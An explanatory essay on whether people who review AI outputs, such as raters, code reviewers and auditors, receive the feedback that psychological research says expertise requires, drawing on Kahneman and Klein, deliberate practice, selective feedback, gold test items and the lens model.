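# Do reviewers of AI outputs get the feedback that expertise requires?

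## What expertise requires, and who reviews AI outputs

Reviewing AI output is now ordinary paid work. Developers hire people to score language models' answers, software firms ask engineers to read code that a model wrote, and outside specialists examine whole models and the companies that build them. These reviews are useful only if the reviewers can tell good output from bad, or will learn to with experience. Psychologists who study expertise have described fairly exactly when experience improves people's judgment and when it only makes them more confident. Much depends on whether errors leave visible signs and on what people find out afterwards about their judgments, and reviewers of AI cannot count on visible signs or later feedback.

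Suppose a user tells a chatbot that one calf has been sore since a long flight and asks whether seeing a doctor can wait until next week. The chatbot attributes the pain to a strained muscle and recommends rest. A rater working through a queue of replies finds this one clear and sensible, approves it, and moves on to the next, which is about mortgages. The rater may have made a serious mistake, because soreness in one calf after a flight can also come from a blood clot, and a week is far too long to wait if it does.

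The rater has little chance of learning whether that approval was right. An ultrasound scan would show whether there was a clot, but any scan would happen in a hospital with no connection to the rater. If a contractor made up the question to test the chatbot, there is no patient to scan. Even a clear scan would not show that the approval was right. Most sore calves are harmless, so a reply that never mentions clots will turn out well for most of the people who read it and very badly for a few. To learn from outcomes, the rater would need to see many of them and to know what each reply had left out.

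The scan is an example of outcome feedback, which shows after the event whether a judgment was true and comes from a source that does not depend on other people's opinions. An engineer who approved a program gets the same kind of feedback when it crashes. Agreement feedback shows only whether a judgment matched someone else's. The rater might hear that four out of five colleagues approved the same reply, or that a supervisor would have rejected it. This feedback is quick and easy to get, but it is only as reliable as the colleagues' own judgment. If they also fail to think of clots, their agreement will confirm the rater's mistake. Process feedback describes how the rater makes judgments. An analyst might review the rater's last thousand decisions and report that long replies won approval more often than short ones, whether or not they were correct. The rater then knows which habit to drop,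 but not whether any particular approval was right.

A reviewer, in the broad sense, is anyone whose job is to judge AI outputs or models. Raters score or compare single outputs, often to produce data that developers use to train or test their models. Code reviewers decide whether AI-written software may be put into use. Auditors judge a whole model or its developer, for instance whether the model is safe enough to release. These jobs differ in the feedback they can provide. A code reviewer may see a test fail within an hour, but a security hole can go unnoticed for years. An auditor delivers few verdicts, and a verdict of "safe" is not confirmed on any particular date.

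### Intuition as recognition

The best-known account of when to trust a professional's judgment is *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), a collaboration between two psychologists who had expected to disagree. Daniel Kahneman belonged to the "heuristics and biases" school, whose researchers had spent decades documenting errors in intuitive judgment, mostly in the laboratory. Gary Klein belonged to the "naturalistic decision making" school, whose researchers study skilled people at work and tend to admire them. After comparing their views over several years, the two found that they agreed most of the time.

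Klein and Kahneman each had a formative case. Klein and his colleagues studied the commanders of firefighting companies and found that they usually thought of only one option, where the researchers had expected them to compare two. The commanders recognised the kind of fire, thought of a course of action, and imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work. If it had a flaw, they amended it, and they turned to another option only if that failed. Kahneman, as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, assessed candidates for officer training. He felt that he came to know each candidate and could predict how they would do. Statistics from the officer school then showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt the same insight when he assessed candidates, which he called the illusion of validity.

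Kahneman did receive outcome feedback, but it was a statistic about the assessments in general, and it did not change his confidence in his judgment of each case. One anecdote proves little, but it is a reason to worry that a monthly accuracy score may not train reviewers well.

The two authors use Herbert Simon's definition of intuition to explain how the firefighters and the young army psychologist could both be typical. Simon, who had studied chess masters, wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A situation provides a cue, and the cue brings to mind something in the expert's memory that provides the answer. A small child recognises a dog in the same way, without being able to list what makes it a dog. Simon and his colleague William Chase estimated that chess masters can immediately recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns of pieces. Nurses in an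 intensive care unit for newborns could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, but at first could not say how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and identified a set of cues, some of which were absent from the medical literature and a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

If intuition is recognition, two requirements follow. There must be something to recognise, and the judge must have had the chance to learn it.

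Kahneman and Klein define a valid cue as an observable feature that bears a stable relation to the fact being judged. Whether an environment offers valid cues doesn't depend on who is judging. A burning building very likely shows early signs of collapse, so an experienced fire commander's unease about a floor deserves respect. Public information is unlikely to contain signs of where a share price is heading, because traders would already have acted on them and moved the price. Valid cues need not make the outcome certain. Poker counts as a high-validity game because good players reliably find the better bets, even though they lose many hands. The judge also doesn't have to be able to name the cues, as long as someone could in principle.

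For AI outputs, the answer surely varies from fault to fault. Anyone who knows that the clot should be mentioned can see that it is missing. But an invented reference to a medical journal may look exactly like a genuine one, in which case a reviewer can't tell them apart from the text alone. Cues may also stop being valid when the model changes, since a rater who has learned one model's telltale mistakes may find that its successor makes different ones.

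The chance to learn consists of prolonged practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". The amount of practice needed depends on the skill. Chess mastery takes about 10,000 hours by one estimate, while a child needs far less practice to tell dogs from cats. Some of the experience can be second-hand or imaginary; fire commanders learn patterns partly by thinking and talking about fires they never attended. The sore calf shows why feedback must also be unequivocal. Even if the rater heard that the user had recovered within the week, the reply could have been good or bad, or the user could have ignored it.

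Kahneman and Klein also claim that people with enough talent will eventually develop skill if they have valid cues and good feedback. Their own example of baseball scouts doesn't quite fit this claim. The scouts had every opportunity to learn which young players would succeed, but according to Michael Lewis's *Moneyball*, they overlooked important variables and gave too much weight to a player's looks. Perhaps their feedback was poorer than it seemed, but it is safer to treat valid cues and good feedback as necessary and leave open whether they are enough.

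A second difficulty is that nobody can look up how valid an environment is. Over fifteen years, Philip Tetlock found that highly educated political experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-range forecasts. Kahneman and Klein inferred from this failure that the events themselves were unpredictable. The inference is reasonable in that case, but as a general method it is close to circular. If experts doing badly shows that the environment was invalid, and experts doing well shows that it was valid, no result could count against the theory. Avoiding this circularity requires an independent test of whether the cues carry information.

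Statistical models can help show whether people judge poorly because their cues are worthless or because they use good cues inconsistently. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality profiles whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. He had the patients' actual categories from an independent source. For each clinician, he fitted a simple formula that reproduced how the clinician weighted the test's eleven scales, then compared the formula's accuracy with the clinician's on new cases. The formulas were nearly always more accurate. The cues therefore carried information, and the clinicians had learned something about how to use them, but they applied their own rules inconsistently and reached different conclusions on different occasions. Low accuracy among reviewers of AI outputs could likewise have either cause, and the remedies would be quite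 different.

A developer who lacks the outcomes needed to train reviewers can't solve the problem by handing the judging to an algorithm, as findings like Goldberg's tempt people to do, because fitting an algorithm takes the same outcomes. Algorithms do often judge better than people. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons between clinical judgment and mechanical prediction, in which the mechanical method did better in 63, the clinicians did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65. Kahneman and Klein think that people lose mainly where the cues are weak, because a formula finds weak cues more reliably and always applies them. But they list a reliable and measurable criterion among the conditions for building such a formula, which here means that somebody has to know which past cases turned out to be faulty.

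The two authors hold, without exception, that a judge's own confidence does not show whether an intuition is sound. Skilled recognition and a crude rule of thumb both produce a single answer that feels right, and people have no internal way to tell them apart. Confidence depends on how well the pieces of evidence fit together, and thin, repetitive evidence fits together very well. In one of their examples, people are told that Julie, a university student about to graduate, read fluently at the age of four, and are asked to guess her grade average. Most give a figure about as impressive as the early reading, although the two are only loosely related. They have answered an easier question than the one they were asked, an error called attribute substitution.

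A fluent chatbot reply seems especially likely to cause this mistake. The rater has to decide whether the reply is correct, but may instead answer the easier question of whether it sounds knowledgeable. Experiments are needed to show whether raters do this, but the theory implies that those who do will not notice.

### The same conditions in other professions

If these are the right conditions, they should separate the professions that produce experts from those that do not. James Shanteau attempted to sort professions this way in 1992, and Kahneman and Klein reproduce his lists. He found evidence of real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found that experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions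 officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly.

Grain inspectors and admissions officers both grade one item after another all day, as raters of AI outputs do. On Shanteau's analysis, the two jobs differ in how predictable the outcomes are, how much experience people gather and how good their feedback is. He added that experts do better with static material than with things that change. A sample of grain stays the same, while an applicant goes on to have four years of life that the file did not contain. A paragraph of chatbot text is also static, which should help the rater, but the fact that matters may lie outside the text, such as the condition of somebody's leg.

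The lists need careful reading because researchers define expertise differently. Shanteau counted as experts those whom their own profession recognises as having the highest skill. Klein's school mostly does the same, relying on colleagues' opinions backed by a record of success. Kahneman's school prefers to compare professionals with the best statistical model that the available information allows. An experienced clinician can do better than every novice but worse than the model, and so be an expert only by the first standard. A company that promotes its "best raters" on the word of other raters is also relying on peer judgment, perhaps without noticing.

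Nurses, physicians and auditors of company accounts appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. An auditor might be expert on "hard" data, such as the sums that customers owe, and do much worse on "soft" data, such as hints of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, meaning skill at some of a profession's tasks and little or none at others. They believe it is the rule. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Financial analysts may be good at judging whether a firm's products will sell but have no skill at judging whether its shares are cheap.

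The harm arises because professionals and onlookers alike have trouble seeing where expertise ends. In a joint interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman said that experts do not know exactly where the boundaries of their expertise lie. He again attributes this to feedback. An intelligence analyst or a psychotherapist gets plenty of feedback on short-term judgments, which rightly builds confidence. Feedback on long-term judgments is late, sparse and ambiguous, but the confidence from short-term work extends to them too. A code reviewer could easily end up in this position. Ordinary bugs make tests fail the same afternoon, so the reviewer becomes good at spotting them and knows it. Judging whether the same code will resist an attacker feels like more of the same work, but the reviewer may have had no feedback on those judgments.

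Klein is more hopeful. The experts he studied often recognise when a case is unusual and slow down, which he considers part of real expertise. The two authors agree that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists tend to decline questions outside their competence, and they link this to standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. It would be rash to expect the same restraint from people who never see or bear the consequences of their mistakes.

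Misleading feedback is worse than no feedback. Robin Hogarth introduced the term "wicked environment" for settings in which people learn the wrong lessons from experience. His best example, borrowed from the physician and essayist Lewis Thomas, is an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to predict typhoid. When he sensed on his rounds that a patient was about to develop the disease, he felt the patient's tongue to confirm it, then moved on to the next patient without washing his hands. His predictions came true because he was spreading the infection. The confirmations were prompt and clear, so they met the feedback condition as worded, yet each year on the ward would have made him more certain and more dangerous.

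Rating involves a partly similar loop. Developers use raters' approvals to train models, and the models then produce more of what raters approved. If a group of raters mistakenly favors confident answers, they will see more and more of them and come to think that good answers normally sound that way. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Getting no feedback can also mislead raters if they take the lack of complaints for success, and getting only some feedback creates a separate statistical problem.

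### Practice and mere experience

"Opportunity to learn" is a vague phrase, and even a rater who has judged fifty thousand replies may not have had much of it. *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993) collected evidence that people settle well below the level they could reach and stay there unless something pushes them to improve. In one early study, typesetters with about ten years in the trade increased their output by between 58% and 97% over twenty weeks after they were offered a bonus for higher performance.

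Ericsson and colleagues attribute improvement to deliberate practice, meaning activities designed to improve performance. The learner has to pay attention and make an effort, and the task has to fit what the learner already knows. Feedback must be immediate and informative, and the learner must be able to repeat the same or a similar task. Ideally, a teacher diagnoses the individual's errors and sets exercises to correct them. Ericsson and colleagues say that without feedback, efficient learning is impossible and even highly motivated people improve only minimally. They add that repetition alone does little to improve accuracy in particular, which is what matters in a reviewer.

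"The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance" distinguishes deliberate practice from work and play. At work, people have to perform their best immediately and mistakes cost money, so they rely on methods they already trust. In a three-hour baseball game, a batter may see between five and fifteen pitches, of which one or two bear on a particular weakness. In three hours with a dedicated pitcher, the batter can work on that weakness several hundred times. A rater's shift is more like the game. A rater who tends to overlook a dangerous diagnosis may see two replies a week where it matters, scattered among questions about mortgages and holiday plans. Deliberate practice for this rater would be an afternoon of judging two hundred medical replies, half of them with a dangerous omission, and being told the correct answer after each judgment.

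The idea took shape in music, where advanced students can get feedback from their own playing between lessons, an advantage that raters lack. *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019) describes how an advanced student holds the desired sound in mind, plays, hears the difference and tries again. Beginners cannot do this yet. In video recordings, children aged seven to nine failed to notice their mistakes and played the piece through a few times with essentially no improvement. A rater who does not think of clots is in the same position, because nothing in the reply seems wrong to them.

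More hours of practice do not improve skill indefinitely. Ericsson and Harwell cite a comparison in which older professional pianists had averaged 57,739 hours of solitary practice and young experts 17,927, yet the older group played no better. Much of the older pianists' later practice had served to maintain a level they had reached decades before, and their age no doubt affected the comparison too. A handbook chapter by Ericsson concludes more generally that merely doing routine work proficiently may lead to no further improvement.

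Psychologists have argued for years about how much of expertise deliberate practice explains. The original study compared violinists at a music academy. By the age of twenty, the best had practised for more than 10,000 hours on average, the good ones about 7,800 and the least accomplished group about 4,600. Ericsson and colleagues concluded that differences in practice largely explain why people finally reach different levels, and they gave inborn talent almost no role.

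Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions*, tested this by pooling 88 studies, with 11,135 participants in total, that related people's accumulated hours of practice to their performance. The usual measure is the share of variance explained (the square of the correlation), which would be 100% if hours predicted performance perfectly and zero if they predicted nothing. It was 12% across all fields and under 1% for professions, where it did not differ significantly from zero. The researchers later corrected some of their numbers, and *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) gives revised figures of 14% overall and 1% for professions.

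Ericsson replied more than once that they had measured the wrong thing. They had counted any structured activity aimed at better performance as deliberate practice, and Ericsson (2020), in *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, objected that this definition included activities such as attending lectures. The reanalysis by Ericsson and Harwell kept only studies with a reproducible measure of performance and an estimate of practice that was aimed at that performance and was either solitary or individually supervised. In these studies, practice explained 29% of the variance in performance, or 61% after correcting for measurement error. The table compares the results; for the reanalysis, the figures for single fields are the squares of the published correlations.

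| Field | 2014 meta-analysis | After correction | 2019 reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 24% | 25% |
| Music | 21% | 23% | 50% |
| Sports | 18% | 20% | 34% |
| Education | 4% | 5% | 10% (one study) |
| Professions | under 1% | 1% | no study qualified |
| All fields | 12% | 14% | 29% |

Both sides have a point. Sitting in a lecture does not meet the 1993 description, which includes immediate feedback and repeated attempts. But Hambrick and colleagues show that Ericsson's writings were inconsistent about whether a teacher must design the practice or performers may design it themselves. In an earlier commentary, he had rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including several he had previously cited in support of his own view and some he had co-written. The reanalysis uses only fourteen correlations, and its 61% also depends on assumed reliabilities. That figure comes from dividing the 29%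 by the product of 0.6, for people's memory of their practice, and 0.8, for the performance measures. Ericsson and Harwell chose both values as reasonable estimates from patchy evidence.

Professions are the category most relevant to reviewers, but there is little evidence about them. The figure from Macnamara and colleagues comes from seven correlations and 321 people, who were computer programmers, military pilots, football referees and insurance sellers. Seven correlations cannot establish that practice is useless in professional work. Some of the hours may not even have been relevant, since the researchers who studied referees noted that most of the training they had counted did little for the accuracy of decisions in a match. No study of professionals meets Ericsson's stricter criteria. So neither side of the dispute has shown much about people who judge for a living, and a low percentage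 from this literature is no argument against training them.

The dispute also concerns differences between people, which is a separate question from whether a given person improves. Hambrick and colleagues stress this distinction and regard it as uncontroversial that training can produce very large gains within one person. Their meta-analysis left out experiments that trained some people and compared them with others who got no training. A firm deciding whether to give its raters feedback needs to know how feedback would affect the raters it has, and it can learn that only from such experiments.

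One result bears on Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Macnamara and colleagues sorted the activities by how predictable the task environment was. Practice explained 24% of the variance where predictability was high, as in running, 12% where it was moderate, as in fencing, and 4% where it was low, as in handling an emergency in the air. This fits the idea that practice helps where there is a regularity to learn. The support is loose because predictability here meant how much the situation can change while a person is acting, and a fault in a finished text does not change.

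### Judging by intuition and judging by checking

The conditions apply to intuitive judgment, which comes to mind without deliberate reasoning. Psychologists often assign it to "System 1", which covers automatic and almost effortless mental operations, and contrast it with "System 2", which is slow and effortful and handles tasks such as multiplying 17 by 24. Kahneman and Klein assign the checking of intuitions to System 2 and illustrate the difference with a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball; how much is the ball? Ten cents comes to mind at once, but it is wrong because the bat would then cost $1.10 by itself. About half the students at universities such as Harvard and MIT got the puzzle wrong, and the error rate reached 90% at somewhat less selective ones. The students could have caught the mistake by adding the two prices,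 which doesn't require years of practice with feedback.

In much of their work, reviewers can test an output or look up its claims. A code reviewer who suspects that a program will fail on an empty file can run it on one. A rater reviewing an answer about calf pain after a long flight can consult a clinical reference, which will prominently mention blood clots. The verdict then depends on the test result or the source, and the reviewer's expertise matters much less. A lack of good feedback is therefore a strong reason to doubt verdicts based on impressions, but only a weak reason to doubt those based on such checks.

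Checking also has weaknesses. People sometimes skip it because it is difficult and sometimes, as Kahneman and Klein say, because they do not bother. A rater with a quota has an obvious reason not to bother. Kahneman and Klein also mention evidence that human operators become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge, a tendency known as automation bias. A reviewer who spends all day on mostly acceptable machine output seems likely to show it.

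A harder problem is knowing what to check. A rater who accepts a diagnosis of a strained muscle may look up strained muscles, find that rest is the usual advice, and approve the reply. The rater has verified the treatment but, relying on intuition, has not questioned the diagnosis. Klein's fire commanders also began with intuition. They recognized a possible plan and then tested it by deliberate simulation, so they could only test plans that had occurred to them. Even work that looks like pure verification therefore depends partly on trained intuition, which requires valid cues and feedback.

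A checklist might remind reviewers what to look for, but Kahneman and Klein disagree about when checklists help. In the interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein accepts them for repetitive tasks in predictable settings, such as a pilot's routine before take-off. He doubts them in ambiguous settings, because people need expertise to see whether the conditions on a checklist hold. Kahneman answers that checklists are needed most where validity is low, because they may at least restrain overconfidence. For the sore calf, Kahneman's advice seems better, up to a point. A checklist item asking whether the reply mentions any dangerous cause would have made the rater pause, but the rater would still have to know, or look up, which causes of calf pain are dangerous.

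Reviewers cannot check some verdicts when they make them. No test today can settle whether a model will behave well in circumstances that have not yet arisen, or whether advice to one particular person was wise. Reviewers have to rely more on intuition in these cases, which also tend to be the ones where outcomes come late or never.

Where a check exists, reviewers can also learn from it. A code reviewer who writes down a verdict before running the tests gets objective feedback on it within minutes, at least on the faults the tests cover. A reviewer who runs the tests first is equally protected against bad code but has no guess to compare with the result.

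## What a reviewer can learn when most outcomes stay hidden

A reviewer who can't test an output depends on evidence that emerges later, and that evidence is usually lopsided. If a developer discards the outputs that reviewers flag, nobody finds out which of them were sound. The outputs that pass go into use, where some faults cause complaints and others go unnoticed. Reviewers therefore get selective feedback, meaning that they learn the outcomes of only some decisions.

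In 1978, long before Robin Hogarth wrote about wicked environments, he and Hillel Einhorn tried to explain why people stay so confident in judgments that research keeps finding to be poor. Their explanation concerns judgments that people use to choose between actions and later evaluate by the outcome, as in hiring. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, ask how a manager is supposed to assess how rejected applicants would have performed.

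The same question applies to discarded outputs. Suppose a reviewer judges 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are faulty. Each output falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it is faulty and whether the reviewer accepts or discards it.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and discarded | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Passed | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The reviewer missed 40% of the faults, and 130 of the 1,000 judgments (13%) were wrong, including 90 of the 150 flags. But the reviewer never sees this table. The flagged outputs are gone, so the reviewer can't find out which flags were wrong. If a quarter of the missed faults ever surface, the reviewer will learn of only 10 failures among 850 approvals, or 1.2%, and will understandably feel fairly confident.

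### How poor judgment earns a good record

The record looks good largely because most of the outputs were sound. The next table compares this reviewer with four imaginary colleagues who judge the same 1,000 outputs. For all five, a quarter of the faults they let through are later discovered.

| Reviewer | Faults caught | Sound outputs flagged | Wrong judgments | Known failures among passed outputs |
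|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer above | 60 | 90 | 13% | 1.2% |
| A more cautious colleague | 80 | 220 | 24% | 0.7% |
| One who flags 150 at random | 15 | 135 | 22% | 2.5% |
| One who passes everything | 0 | 0 | 10% | 2.5% |
| One who flags 150 sound outputs and no faulty ones | 0 | 150 | 25% | 2.9% |

Even the last reviewer, who could hardly do worse, would hear of no problem with 97% of approvals. A perfect reviewer's rate would be less than three percentage points higher, and a reviewer would have to keep careful count to notice the difference.

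Einhorn and Hogarth list the base rate among the task features that can produce this kind of undeserved success. In review work, the base rate is the share of outputs that are faulty, and it depends on the model. Suppose the developer improves the model until only 1 output in 100 is faulty, while the reviewer still catches 60% of faults and flags 10% of sound outputs. Out of 1,000 outputs, the reviewer now passes 895, including four faulty ones, and hears of one failure, so the reviewer's record has improved tenfold without the reviewer learning anything. Meanwhile, 99 of the reviewer's 105 flags are wrong, and nobody sees those errors either.

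The second feature is the selection ratio, which in hiring means the share of applicants who get the job and here means the share of outputs that pass. The cautious colleague passes fewer outputs and has the best visible record of the five, despite making almost twice as many wrong judgments as the original reviewer. A manager who ranked the five by complaints would promote this person, because the 220 sound outputs they rejected don't count against them. Whether that is the wrong choice depends on how much harm a missed fault does. The extra caution may be worth it for medical replies, but the manager can't tell from complaints alone.

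A third feature is the decision's own effect on the outcome, as with the doctor who spread typhoid. Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter in a busy restaurant who believes he can tell which customers will tip generously and gives them better service. If good service brings good tips, his predictions will come true whether or not he can judge customers. The same can happen to a code reviewer. One AI-written change looks promising, so the reviewer spends an hour tidying it before approving it, and it runs well. Another looks unpromising, and the reviewer reluctantly approves it without tidying it, and it crashes. Both outcomes seem to confirm the reviewer's first impressions, but the hour of tidying may entirely explain the difference.

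The waiter could test his judgment by giving bad service to some customers he expects to tip well and good service to some he expects to tip poorly, then comparing the tips. If his judgment is good, the experiment costs him money, so he has a reason never to run it. The review cites a related observation by the psychologist Kenneth Hammond that controlled experiments are the most powerful way to learn how two things are related, but also the least feasible in ordinary life. Testing a reviewer's judgment is easier, because a specialist can examine a random tenth of the flagged outputs without releasing any of them. This takes the specialist's time but exposes no user to a fault.

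Einhorn and Hogarth also built a formal model in which outcomes depend on the validity of a person's judgment and on these features of the task. They found a wide range of conditions in which people could become and remain overconfident in poor judgment. The 1978 version accounts for how much experience a person has, how often positive and negative feedback arrive, and how much each matters to the person. A single public scandal could therefore outweigh hundreds of uneventful approvals. The model proves that people can remain overconfident in poor judgment, and the arithmetic above proves the same for reviewers, but finding out how many people actually do requires data.

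Memory probably makes the problem worse. In experiments with simulated opinion polls, the psychologist William Estes found that people remembered outcomes as counts instead of proportions. Einhorn and Hogarth point out that to turn a count into a probability, people must also consider the times the event did not happen, which they tend to ignore. A rater may easily remember catching a dozen dangerous replies last month. To know what share of the dangerous replies that was, the rater would also need to know how many they missed, and they can't remember mistakes they never noticed.

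### What reviewers assume about outcomes they never see

A reviewer has to assume something about the hidden outcomes, even if only by default, and the damage from selective feedback depends on that assumption. The most comfortable one is that every flag was right and every passed output was sound unless they hear otherwise. The reviewer in the example would then count 150 faults caught and 10 missed, and estimate a detection rate of 94% when the true rate was 60%. They would also put their overall accuracy at 99%, when it was 87%.

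Berndt Brehmer, another psychologist whom Einhorn and Hogarth cite, noted that people learning from experience, unlike those in a laboratory study, may not know there is anything to learn. Someone who believes the success rate is 99% has no reason to look for a better way to judge.

A reviewer could also make the opposite mistake and assume that the discarded outputs were much like the passed ones. At the known failure rate of 1.2%, the reviewer would expect only about two of the 150 flagged outputs to be faulty, and flagging would seem a waste of time. If the reviewer then stopped flagging, known failures would rise from 10 to 25 per 1,000 outputs. That increase would give the reviewer some evidence of the mistake, but only weak evidence.

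When reviewers learn the outcomes only of outputs they approve, experience can't correct their unfounded suspicions. For example, a rater might come to believe that replies which open with an apology are usually wrong. If the rater flags all of them and the developer discards them, no outcome will ever contradict the belief. A rater who trusts such replies too much will pass them and eventually hear about some of the failures, which slowly corrects the misplaced trust.

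Better assumptions can make up for much of the missing information, even if no further outcomes come to light. Suppose the developer has a random sample of outputs checked thoroughly and tells the reviewer that about 10% are faulty. If the reviewer flagged 150 out of 1,000, at least 50 of those flags were wrong. If the developer also knows that about a quarter of the faults in use ever surface, that is enough to estimate the rest of the table. Ten known failures then imply about 40 missed faults, so the reviewer caught about 60 and flagged about 90 sound outputs by mistake.

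The estimate is rough at first because chance affects how many faults surface. A week with 10 known failures could easily have had 6 or 14, which would put the missed faults at 24 or 56. The estimate steadies over a few months. Finding the share of faults that surface is harder, since faults that never surface aren't counted. Somebody has to search a random sample of passed outputs for unreported faults, and finding a subtle medical omission takes a doctor.

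Einhorn proposed the term "outcome-irrelevant learning structures" for tasks in which good outcomes fail to correct poor judgment, or even reinforce it, because the person misunderstands how the task produces them. Under this definition, learning depends on both the structure of the task and the person's understanding of it. The reviewer with the two extra facts gets the same 10 complaints but can draw a different conclusion from them. However, Einhorn and Hogarth add that people who know the structure of a task do not necessarily learn from it, and that some, like the waiter protecting his tips, may choose not to.

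### What test items can add

Developers can also create feedback by mixing gold items into a reviewer's ordinary work. A gold item is a test item with a label that the developer treats as correct, and the reviewer cannot tell it from the other items. Reviewers can quickly get feedback on the gold items they pass as well as those they flag, which avoids the selection bias in natural feedback. The difficulty is including enough gold items.

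Suppose a reviewer judges 200 items a day, of which 5% are gold, and 10% of the gold items are faulty, the same rate as in the ordinary work. The reviewer then sees ten gold items a day, one of them faulty. The developer can use only the faulty gold items to estimate the share of faults that the reviewer catches. The standard error of this estimate, which measures how far off it is likely to be by chance, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the detection rate and n is the number of faulty gold items. If the detection rate is 60%, a standard error of 5 percentage points requires n = 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05² = 96. At one faulty gold item a day, this takes 96 working days, or more than four months.

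A standard error of 5 points is a loose target, since the true rate could still be anywhere between about 50% and 70%. If the developer then trained the reviewer, waited another 96 days and found a detection rate of 70%, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points, so the apparent 10-point gain could still be due to chance.

Errors on sound items show up much sooner. The reviewer sees nine sound gold items a day, so it takes four days to see the 36 needed to estimate a false alarm rate of 10% to the same precision. If a developer reports only an overall accuracy score, that score may therefore mostly measure how the reviewer treats sound items. The score can also be perverse, since the reviewer in the example would get 87% on these gold items, while a colleague who passed everything without reading it would get 90%.

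A developer can fix the shortage by planting more faults. If half the gold items were faulty, a reviewer would see five faulty ones a day and reach 96 in about four weeks. The share of faulty items in the whole queue would rise only from 10% to 12%, too little for most people to notice. The developer could instead pool the results of 20 reviewers and have 96 faulty gold items within five days, but the pooled figure would not measure any individual reviewer's performance.

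Gold items can be used both to measure a reviewer and to teach one, but they teach slowly. With one faulty gold item a day and a detection rate of 60%, the reviewer misses two a week, and those two misses are the chances to learn to recognise a fault. If there are ten equally common kinds of fault, the reviewer will miss a gold example of any given kind about once every five weeks. That is far less practice than working on one weakness several hundred times in an afternoon. Natural failures would supply more lessons, ten a week in the example, if every complaint reached the person who had approved the output. But these lessons would come late, and only from faults noticeable enough to cause a complaint.

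Gold items also depend on accurate labels. If the person who labelled the reply about the sore calf did not think of a blood clot either, the reviewer who spots the omission will be marked down for it.

### Separating the reviewer's skill from the difficulty of the task

Researchers can use Egon Brunswik's lens model to tell whether a reviewer's errors come from weak cues or from poor use of good ones, which counts of hits and misses do not show. In the model, a judge can infer a fact only from a set of cues. Researchers compare how the cues relate to the fact with how they relate to the judgment.

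To apply it to a rater, researchers would take several hundred replies whose true quality they had established independently. They would record some cues for each reply, such as its length, the number of sources it cites and whether it mentions any danger signs. They would then find the weighted sum of the cues that best predicts the true quality, and a second weighted sum that best predicts the rater's scores. The lens model equation, which dates from 1964, connects the two:

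r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

All five terms are correlations, which are 1 for a perfect relation and 0 for none.

- r, achievement, is the correlation between the judgments and the facts.
- Re, environmental predictability, is the correlation between the facts and the best prediction of them from the cues.
- Rs, consistency, is the correlation between the judgments and the best prediction of them from the same cues. It is high when the judge applies the same weights every time.
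- G, matching, is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. It is high when the judge gives the cues the weights they deserve.
- C is the correlation between what the two predictions leave unexplained. It is positive when the judge makes good use of something the weighted sums omit, such as a further cue or a combination of cues.

If C is zero, achievement is the product of matching, consistency and predictability. A rater with a matching of 0.7 and a consistency of 0.8 would achieve 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.45, on a task with a predictability of 0.8, but only 0.22 on a task with a predictability of 0.4. Even a rater with perfect matching and consistency would achieve only 0.40 on the second task, less than the first rater does on the first. So a firm cannot compare raters who work on different kinds of output by their accuracy alone.

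The equation can also be used to estimate how much a remedy could help. On the harder task, perfect consistency would raise the rater's achievement from 0.22 to 0.28, and perfect weights would raise it to 0.32. Knowledge from outside the weighted sums could add more than one might expect from a "leftover" term. With C at 0.3, the rater's achievement on that task would be 0.39.

Predictability in this sense depends on which cues the researchers include. For invented journal references, Re may be close to zero if the reviewer only reads the text and close to 1 if the reviewer looks them up. A low Re is therefore a reason to ask what else a reviewer could look at before concluding that nobody could do the job well.

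### Fifty years of lens model studies

Karelaia and Hogarth's 2007 working paper, *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled 78 papers from 1954 to 2006, covering 259 judgment tasks and almost 320,000 individual judgments. (The 2008 journal version counts 249 tasks.) They left out studies without independent facts to judge against, including those that compared one person's judgments only with other people's. Average achievement was 0.55, matching 0.81, consistency 0.80 and predictability 0.79.

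The averages agree with Goldberg's finding about clinicians. A formula that applied each judge's own weights with perfect consistency would have averaged 0.64, compared with the judges' 0.55. Among experts, however, the formula had almost no advantage. Experts had a C of 0.17, compared with 0.03 for novices, which suggests that they were using information the researchers had not put into the formula. Experts were no more accurate than novices overall, though only 27 of the tasks involved experts and those tasks were somewhat less predictable.

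Across all the tasks, neither matching nor consistency was related to predictability, which complicates the idea that skill grows where cues are valid. People did about equally well on both in noisy and orderly settings, but the setting limited how accurate their judgments could be. In the field studies, though, consistency rose with predictability, with a correlation of 0.52. Those studies are closer to reviewing, so they deserve more weight here, but this comparison included only 45 of them. Reviewers may also find matching harder than most of the people studied did, because a page of text has a great many cues. Matching averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more.

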